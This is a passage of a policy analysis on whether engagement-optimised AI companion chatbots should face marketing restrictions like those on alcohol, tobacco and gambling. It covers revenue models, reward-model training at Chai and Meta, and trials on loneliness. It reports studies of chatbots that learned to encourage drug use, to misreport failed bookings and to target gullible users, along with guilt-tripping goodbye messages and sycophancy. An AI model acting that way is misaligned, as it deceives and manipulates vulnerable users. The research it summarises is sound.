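# Should AI companions built to maximise engagement face marketing restrictions like those on alcohol, tobacco and gambling?

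## What AI companions are and what the proposal would restrict

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or sells for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, as a friend, partner or confidant. The user picks or invents a character, often gives it a face and a voice, and talks to it over weeks or months. The software stores details from earlier conversations and brings them up in later ones. People use companions for entertainment, advice, romance, sex and companionship. California and New York already have laws on them. A further proposal would limit advertising for companions, at least those tuned to keep people talking and coming back, much as many countries limit advertising for alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

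An AI companion is a character built on a large language model, the same kind of program that runs ChatGPT. Developers add a persona, a memory store, and cues that make the output read as a person's, such as typing indicators and a spoken "um" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). The idea is much older than large language models. People confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA even though it turned their own sentences back on them as questions. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot meant as a friend, in China in 2014, and the American app Replika followed in 2017.

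### The products

The clearest examples of AI companions are dedicated apps. According to *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a walkthrough of five widely used apps, Replika gives each user one companion, an animated figure in a room the user can furnish, and begins with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. On Character.AI, users have made over 18 million characters for one another to talk to. Candy AI sells made-to-order romantic and sexual partners, mainly through its website. Linky has a marketplace of characters, most of them sexualised women, along with daily tasks and a game centre that includes slot-machine games.

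Large platforms have also added companions to services people already use for other purposes. Meta put AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that AI friends could serve people who feel they have too few friends. xAI gave paying subscribers to its Grok chatbot a set of animated characters, including a flirtatious anime girl called Ani. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) counts these characters alongside dedicated companion apps and also includes general assistants that can come to fill the same role.

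ChatGPT is the obvious example. OpenAI sells it for work and information, but some people use it for companionship. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old model protested until OpenAI restored it for paying users. An assistant falls outside the definition above unless its maker also designs or sells it for a relationship. Where a rule draws that line matters because ChatGPT's app alone has reached a billion monthly users, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower.

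The two groups differ fairly sharply in how long people use them. Character.AI's chief executive told a court in October 2026 that active users average about 120 minutes a day. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), from the market researcher Apptopia, put ChatGPT at about 22 minutes and Meta AI at 9.5, based on a panel of American devices. The comparison is rough because Character.AI's figure is the company's own and covers users worldwide, but differences in method probably don't explain all of a five-to-one gap.

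### Users and revenue

Character.AI's finances are the best documented of any AI companion company because it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's staff told users that the service would stay up while it sought a buyer and would shut down if none came forward. Any sale must be completed by 17 December.

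The filing included a sworn declaration by the chief executive, which Rijo (2026) describes in detail in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The declaration put the service at about 12 million monthly users, well below the 20 million that Claypool and others had cited. In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The user count and the 120-minute average are undated, so either could describe the service before or after the company shut under-18s out of open-ended chat, a process that took several months from October 2025.

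PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) put the AI companion market's mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. In-app purchases rose about 30% on the previous quarter, faster than in any other type of generative AI app, according to Sensor Tower data reported by DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site. The highest earners were PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta. The industry is still small. Sensor Tower expected purchases in AI apps of all kinds to pass $4 billion in the first half of the year, and companions would account for less than a tenth of that. But app-store data exclude what people pay on websites, which is most of what a seller like Candy AI earns.

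Counts of companion apps vary widely. The data firm Appfigures counted 337 that were earning money in mid-2025. A year later Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space, listed 4,346, presumably because it also included apps that earned no money.

### Where the money comes from

Companion companies live on subscriptions, purchases inside the app, and advertising. These reward longer use to different degrees.

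Subscribers pay a flat fee, which is $9.99 a month for Character.AI's paid tier, so each extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing costs without adding revenue. Subscription revenue depends instead on retention, the share of users who are still using a product after a set time such as 30 days. Someone who feels attached to a character is more likely to renew, so a subscription business has reason to encourage attachment even when it also has reason to limit chat time.

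Purchases inside the app tie income more closely to what happens in the relationship. Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation game with AI characters, sells coins for food and gifts that raise a character's "intimacy" with the player. It also sells a second currency for story chapters and key interactions, and a subscription that speeds up the relationship. The app took $3.0 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous 30 days, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？*, 2026). Downloads rose 74%, so most of the growth came from higher spending per download, which went from about $1.65 to about $4.50. Longer use raises income here because it gives the player more chances to buy.

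Advertising rewards companion apps most directly for users' time and return visits because it pays by the view. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat and shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters when the user closes it. Companion apps have a strong incentive to sell advertising because fewer than 5% of their users subscribe, according to a Deepsee.io estimate cited by Rijo. Character.AI began selling advertising in mid-2025, and its monthly revenue grew fivefold in 13 months.

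More minutes do not always mean more profit, though. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS, while its revenue from all sources was $5.3 million in August. If the count of 12 million users held at the time, the average user brought in about 44 cents a month and used about 58 cents of computing. Wrtn, a Seoul company with storytelling apps for anime and game fans, takes in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 users, Osawa reported for The Information. That is about $17 each. A company in Wrtn's position can afford long sessions, but one in Character.AI's position might do better with shorter ones if people kept coming back and more of them paid.

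### What counts as a marketing restriction

A marketing restriction is a rule on how a company may promote a product. Governments can also set age limits on who may use the product, such as a ban on romantic chat for 15-year-olds, or design rules on how the company must build it, such as a requirement that the chatbot remind users at intervals that it is software. They can tax the product to raise its price, or make the company legally liable, so that it has to pay after someone comes to harm. The families who sued Character.AI over their children's deaths were asking for this kind of payment. Governments usually combine these measures. Most tax cigarettes, forbid their sale to children and restrict their advertising, which makes it hard to tell how much the advertising rule achieved by itself.

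Lawmakers and industry bodies have used five main tools on alcohol, tobacco and gambling:

- **Channel bans** close a medium to the product. The United States took cigarette advertising off television and radio in 1971.
- **Audience thresholds** allow an advertisement only where minors make up less than a set share of the audience. American drinks producers have voluntary codes of this type, which ask for an audience that is roughly three-quarters adults of drinking age.
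- **Content rules** govern what the advertisement may say or show. In Britain a gambling advertisement may not suggest that betting is a way out of money trouble.
- **Sponsorship bans** keep the brand off teams and events. The European Union forbade tobacco companies to sponsor cross-border events in a directive of 2003.
- **Compulsory warnings** make the seller carry a message against its own product.

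A partial ban prohibits advertising through some channels, while a comprehensive ban prohibits it through nearly all of them, including sponsorship and promotions such as free samples or free bets.

"Marketing" for AI companions covers activities that differ in whom they reach and what they do. One is acquisition advertising, which is meant to win new users. Linky, for example, has advertised on Meta's platforms as a way to build a digital girlfriend who looks like "a friend, colleague, or ex", according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Such advertising is the closest to a beer commercial, and the existing rules for alcohol, tobacco and gambling fit it with little adjustment.

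A re-engagement message is a notification, email or unprompted chat message meant to bring an existing user back. On Linky, Rauh and colleagues found unsolicited messages from characters, or possibly people, the user had never spoken to. Tobacco law offers no model for this because the product itself cannot contact the customer. Online gambling, with its notifications and bonus offers, is a closer comparison. But messages from a companion are also part of what the user signed up for, and someone who likes being asked how an interview went may not see the question as advertising. A rule against such messages would restrict both marketing and product design.

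In-chat advertising promotes other products inside a conversation with a chatbot. Kontext, a start-up that raised $10 million in April 2025, places advertisements based on what the user and the chatbot are discussing. The worry here is more about what a trusted character can sell to someone confiding in it than about recruiting users to companions. A limit on in-chat advertising would also cut off some of the income that depends most directly on how long users chat, so it might change how companies build the product as well as what users see. It might equally lead them to sell more coins and gifts.

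### The argument in six premises

The case for restriction runs as follows.

1. Companies optimise these products for engagement, that is, they choose the model, the features or the messages because these raise time spent, messages sent or return visits.
2. The products harm a substantial number of the people who use them.
3. The harm is of the kind that justifies special treatment of vice goods: legal products whose pleasures come at once, whose costs come later, and which some users consume more of than they themselves want to.
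4. Marketing adds to uptake or to harm.
5. Restrictions would reduce that uptake or harm at an acceptable cost.
6. The restrictions are lawful, and they add something that the alternatives do not.

Premise 1 mostly determines which companions the proposal would cover. Governments restricted beer advertising without first showing that brewers had designed beer to keep people drinking, and someone could likewise argue for restricting the marketing of companions based on harm alone. The rule would then cover every companion, including one designed to keep sessions short.

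One of premises 2 and 3 is true without the other more often than the debate suggests. A ladder with a weak rung, for example, harms people but isn't a vice good, and it should be recalled. Claypool takes a similar view of companions, calling them unsafe and defective, especially for children. On that view, limiting advertising is far too weak a response, and anyone who compares companions to alcohol concedes too much to the companies.

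Premise 4 needs evidence about marketing itself, because a product can also grow by word of mouth or, as Enjoy-AI Town did last November, mainly by earning more per download. Premise 5 must account for what people lose when they never hear of a product that would have helped them. *AI Companions*, a policy paper from the think tank American Action Forum, cites studies in which companions reduced loneliness nearly as much as talking to another person, and recommends that policymakers identify specific harms and target them. Premise 6 depends partly on constitutional law, especially in the United States, and partly on how the advertising rule compares with the alternatives. If an age limit or a design rule would prevent the same harm, the advertising rule would add little.

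The case for a comprehensive ban depends on all six premises holding for adults as well as minors, and for nearly every form of promotion. The case for a narrower rule depends on them only for the people and promotions it covers, so someone can reject a premise as a general claim and still accept a rule that does not depend on it. Someone who finds the evidence of harm too weak for adults may find it strong enough for 14-year-olds, and support an audience threshold. Someone who believes that lonely people find these apps with or without advertising could still object to a character that messages them at midnight. A court that struck down a ban on truthful advertisements might well uphold a rule against telling people that the software loves them.

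## How a chatbot is optimised for engagement

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, and Meta have both published detailed accounts of how they tune chatbots to keep people talking. These accounts are the evidence for premise 1 at those two companies. For most other companies, the evidence is what researchers can observe from outside, which is weaker because a chatbot can turn out clingy without anyone at the company intending it.

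### The training loop

Chai and Meta use much the same procedure.

1. The company logs conversations, together with what the user did after each reply: wrote back, asked for a different reply, gave a thumbs-up, or left.
2. It uses these logs to train a second model, called a reward model. Given a conversation and a possible next reply, the reward model estimates, for example, how likely the user is to write back.
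3. It uses those estimates to change what users see. The quick way is to generate several replies and show only the one with the highest score. The more thorough way is to retrain the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies in the first place.
4. It runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares how much they chat or how many return.
5. It keeps the winner, and people's conversations with that version become the logs for the next round.

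Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described an early version of this loop at Chai in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They started with GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took their labels from users' behaviour in 50 million logged conversation fragments. One rule counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting after it, and another did so if the user did not press the button for a different reply. At each turn the chatbot generated four replies and showed the user the one that scored best.

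They tested each rule, and the two combined, on separate groups of new users for thirty days. The changes below are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued chat made conversations much longer but did the least for retention. Rewarding replies that users were content to keep hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention by twice as much as rewarding continued chat. The simplest explanation is that these users got fewer bad replies and liked the app more. But Chai judged its reward models by conversation length and retention, so even changes that just made the chatbot better count as engagement optimisation. Adding a one-second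 delay cut conversation length by 3%.

Chai gained less from training on the ratings that users gave deliberately. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. A model that predicted whether users would keep chatting lengthened them by about 50% in the largest test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chai asked for ratings on only 5% of replies, so it had far fewer to learn from. Still, a company that judges its chatbot by conversation length has good reason to trust what users do over what they say, and the two can differ a lot for someone who wishes they used the app less.

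Each tenfold increase in the logs used for training added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice the effect of making the reward model ten times larger. A popular app therefore has an advantage in keeping its users, because it has more of them to learn from.

### What companies have disclosed since

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, names user engagement as the main objective and also compares chat models by retention. Meta has disclosed much more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise the "breadth" of engagement, meaning how regularly people use the characters, and its "depth", meaning how much they use them when they do.

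Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also used real users' behaviour, including whether they wrote back within ten minutes, to choose which replies to train on. It let the model send pictures unprompted, partly because images raised engagement. Meta typically tested each new version on 10% of traffic for a week and compared the results with those from another 10% on the current version. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch raised both the breadth and depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

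The exception was version 12, which reduced depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues traced this setback to overfitting. The new replies scored very well with the reward model, but users did not respond to them. To remedy this, they became more cautious about versions that the reward model rated far above their predecessors.

Meta aimed to maximise engagement, but each version also had to meet a minimum standard in safety tests before release. Nie and colleagues list steerability (how well a character sticks to its description), safety and engagement as their measures, but not whether people benefited from the extra chat.

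Few other companies have published anything comparable, and Nie and colleagues describe the field as largely opaque. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of another companion, Microsoft's Xiaoice, also explicitly optimised for engagement metrics.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

Training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If flattery earned high scores, the chatbot will flatter people more, even if nobody running the training loop decided that it should.

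In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Meta model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft and rewarded replies that supported it. In another, a booking tool failed without users seeing it, and they gave the chatbot low ratings for mentioning the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users to take drugs and reported bookings that had never gone through.

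Williams and colleagues then changed the first scenario so that only 2% of users still rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see background notes hinting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it learned to give them harmful replies while giving sensible ones to nearly everyone else. Neither of the remedies they tried worked well. Mixing in more safety training barely reduced the behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation.

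Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many real people reward bad advice. It matters because a chatbot can learn to give bad advice even when few users reward it. If 2% of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were like this, that would be 240,000 people, and a company that checked only average behaviour would probably miss them.

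Milder flattery is common in real products. Researchers call it sycophancy, and it arises when companies train models on human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that take their side. Cheng and colleagues, in a *Science* study of March 2026, found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), summarises the study and adds that users trusted the flattering models more and wanted to use them more. Optimising a chatbot for return visits will therefore tend to reward flattery too.

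Sycophancy is poor evidence that a particular company intended to maximise engagement. General assistants flatter users too, and training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy even if the company isn't trying to increase the time people spend with the chatbot. The California bill avoids the need to prove intent by covering validation with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".

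### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for manipulation in companion apps at the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which gives the app a clear signal that they are about to go. In logs from three chatbots, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

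They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified them. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, is run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

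Chai's figure is surprising because Chai is the only one of the six companies described above as having a published engagement loop, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that manipulated users at all. Chai's system had probably changed since 2023, but the result is still a reason not to infer how a company trains its chatbot from how the chatbot says goodbye. What counts as manipulation is also debatable, since the most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and a polite host might say "You're leaving already?"

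To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

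| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
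| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The experiments left out a sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, which made up 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but the starting point was close to zero, and the most effective message added about 80 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was the same after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

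Curiosity explained why people stayed longer when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained part of the increase in messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Many people were being polite. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy". A reward model trained on continued chat would score that exchange as a success because the user wrote back.

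People who read the cruder messages, which used restraint, neglect or pressure, were more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Some participants in the earlier experiment complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy or possessive. But the fear-of-missing-out message, which kept people longest, did not measurably harm the company on any of the outcomes. Concern about its reputation might stop a company from letting its characters beg users to stay, but it gives the company little reason to drop the most effective tactic.

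De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the manipulative replies come from. They might result from optimisation, developers' instructions to the chatbot, or a side effect of fine-tuning. On apps full of user-made characters, the users who wrote the characters might also be responsible. The study shows that companion apps often produce replies that raise engagement, but Premise 1 also requires that companies choose those replies because they raise engagement.

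### Rewards, levels and break-ups

An app's features are easier to attribute to the company than the chatbot's replies are, because someone had to build the features. In their walkthrough of five relationship apps (Replika, Linky, HiWaifu, Paradot and Nomi), Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns. They define a dark pattern as an interface that steers or misinforms users, intentionally or not, to the designer's benefit and the users' expense. Many had more to do with getting users to spend money than with keeping them on the app, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X for declining. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

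Several features are plainly meant to bring users back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for the first visit of each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it for switching on notifications. All three track the user's "relationship" with a character through levels, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. A daily login reward has hardly any purpose except to raise return visits, so it is better evidence for premise 1 than a character's sad goodbye.

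The testers also told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most replies expressed sadness or asked for an explanation, and Nomi's included "Wait, please don't go!" The replies were single messages to new accounts in November 2025, so they show what a new user can encounter but not how often. Four of the five apps failed to make clear how to cancel a subscription.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion for between a month and two years, 13 of whom shared excerpts from their chats. The companions repeatedly ended their messages with a question, asked for reassurance that the user loved them, and pushed to make the relationship more serious. One woman's companion would argue with her and then block her. The messages she sent to win the companion back used up her free daily allowance, and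 she had to pay for more.

In the most alarming case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. A user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. The company evidently failed to stop the threat, but probably no one there designed it.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. Their interviews and selected excerpts are good evidence of what users experienced but weaker evidence of design, because they can't show why a chatbot behaves as it does. Several participants were dating general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it wrote that it was worried he would stop talking to it when life got better. OpenAI might have trained the model to write such replies, or the model might have picked them up from romantic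 fiction and a user who was playing along. The sample is also small and probably includes unusually committed users, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their companions online.

### Telling engagement optimisation from usefulness

People also return to things that help them. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, thought the $40 he paid was worth it because talking to his companion was good for his mental health. His visits would look much the same in a company's records as those of someone who wanted to quit but kept returning.

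Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the immediate wish but works against the one they would endorse on reflection. Conversation length and retention measure only users' immediate wishes. For some people the two kinds of wish don't conflict, and an engaging companion may be what they want.

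The most direct test of whether a chatbot is optimised for engagement is whether the company releases new versions because they raise engagement, as Chai and Meta did by their own account. Tracking retention proves little, because nearly every app company does it, presumably including those whose products do people good. A company could instead base approval on whether users say, some weeks later, that they are glad of the time they spent. Outsiders can rarely check a company's release criteria themselves, so they depend on what companies choose to publish, documents that come out in court, or a regulator with the power to demand the test results.

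This test also catches harmless improvements. Chai's reward for replies that users were content to keep would fail it, although it probably made the app better. We should therefore also ask what a company does when more time in the app would harm users' well-being. If a new version adds ten minutes a day but more users report sleeping badly, a company that releases it is, whatever its stated mission, putting engagement first. Real examples are scarce, partly because a company that doesn't measure well-being won't notice a conflict. Character.AI gave up a lot of engagement when it shut under-18s out of open-ended chat, but, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, it did so after several lawsuits, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would have done unprompted.

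An outsider can test for this conflict on a small scale by telling a character that it is two in the morning and that the user has an exam at nine. Suggesting going to bed would count in the app's favour, while suddenly offering to share a secret would count against it, because that gives the user a reason to stay. Meta tracked "preachy" replies as a fault, and it would be useful to know whether these included suggestions to get some sleep.

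Outsiders are best able to test how easy a companion is to leave. They can say goodbye, cancel, delete the account, or stay away for a week and count the notifications. Flourish's result shows that a companion can let people leave. But Chai would do fairly well on goodbyes despite its training methods, and an app could do badly because a user had written a jealous boyfriend character, even if its maker never asked for jealousy. Testers should therefore use the company's own characters where there are any, and repeat the test on many accounts.

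Testers should also vary the sort of person they pretend to be. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well towards users who seemed independent, so a tester who seems busy and self-assured might find nothing wrong with an app that treats lonely, dependent users differently.

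## What the evidence says about harm and benefit

Premise 2 is that AI companions harm a substantial number of their users. Randomised trials are the best way to test this, because when chance decides who gets which chatbot, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. So far, the trials have involved adults, most of whom chatted for a few minutes a day for a month or less. People worry most about longer and heavier use, and about younger users. Surveys and court cases cover these, but they are much worse at showing cause and effect.

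### A month of ChatGPT

In the best-known trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned a type of conversation: free choice, personal questions such as what the person was most grateful for, or impersonal questions such as how history had shaped technology. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does damage elsewhere in life.

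The type of chatbot and conversation made little difference. People given personal questions ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot (0.06, on a scale from 1 to 5). People who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text (0.11, on the same scale). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the same trial, found that the engaging voice also reduced dependence among people who were already highly dependent after the first week. These comparisons hold chatting time constant, which may make the engaging voice look better than it is, since people talked to it for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text).

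In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, participants' average loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

Fang and colleagues' result on heavy use bears most directly on engagement optimisation. People who chatted for longer each day finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but let people choose how long to use them. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week might both chat more and end the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which wouldn't remove that problem.

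The use described as "heavy" was also low compared with typical use of Character.AI. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas Character.AI says its average active user spends about 120. None of the trials described here assigned people anything close to that.

### Making a chatbot warmer

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing what sets a companion apart from an assistant. Working at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, they altered the internal activity of an open model from Meta to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant.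 They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares settings warmer than the model's default with colder ones. The first four rows are in points out of 100. The last two are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from one another, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

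| Outcome | Warm settings compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, connectedness) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm settings made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off. The interval for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. This is strong evidence that, for ordinary adults at this dose, warmth itself neither harms people within a month nor does them lasting good.

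People also tired of the warm settings, rating them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew while liking for the AI fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. This pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by one person in every 11.

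That ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because the pattern is a four-week trend in survey answers, not a diagnosis. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and many people feel a bit sad about losing something even when it was starting to bore them.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and warmer settings put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the default to that peak. Engagement peaked at the same setting, so a company that tunes a chatbot for engagement would probably come close to maximising attachment too, even without measuring it.

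People who spent the month discussing emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this reflects a missed benefit more than harm, because the politics group did better than a separate sample who had chatted only once, while the emotional group did about the same as that sample. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned to the two samples.

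### Companions against word games, strangers and abstinence

Kirk and colleagues mostly compared one chatbot with another, which can't show whether people would be better off with none. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared a real companion app with no chatbot. They asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured as belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. After a week the Replika users felt more in need of company than the word-game players (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), but that gap had gone by day 21.

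Only 155 people finished the trial, so it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. It is evidence against a large effect on loneliness, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on social health. This is a reason to be cautious about the glowing reviews that companion apps receive.

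In a University of British Columbia trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and eased negative mood, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

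The comparison somewhat favours the humans. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the student pairs met briefly in the laboratory first, and that most participants weren't very lonely to begin with. A fellow student can also invite you to something, and a third of the pairs swapped contact details at the end. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions might do more for people with fewer chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly adults.

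Optimising for engagement tends to reward sycophancy, which seems to do slight social harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no AI. People with the agreeable version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

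In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more of other people in person, but neither their mood nor their general wellbeing improved measurably.

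More of the two-week group finished the study (86%, against 74% of the one-day group), and all participants knew what they were giving up, so some of this small effect could come from who stayed and what they expected. The result is also hard to use as evidence against companions in particular, because only about 3% of the conversations participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection. If people get lonelier because they ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing their mother, the cause is not specific to companions, and a rule covering only companions would not address most of that loneliness.

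### Whether the relief lasts

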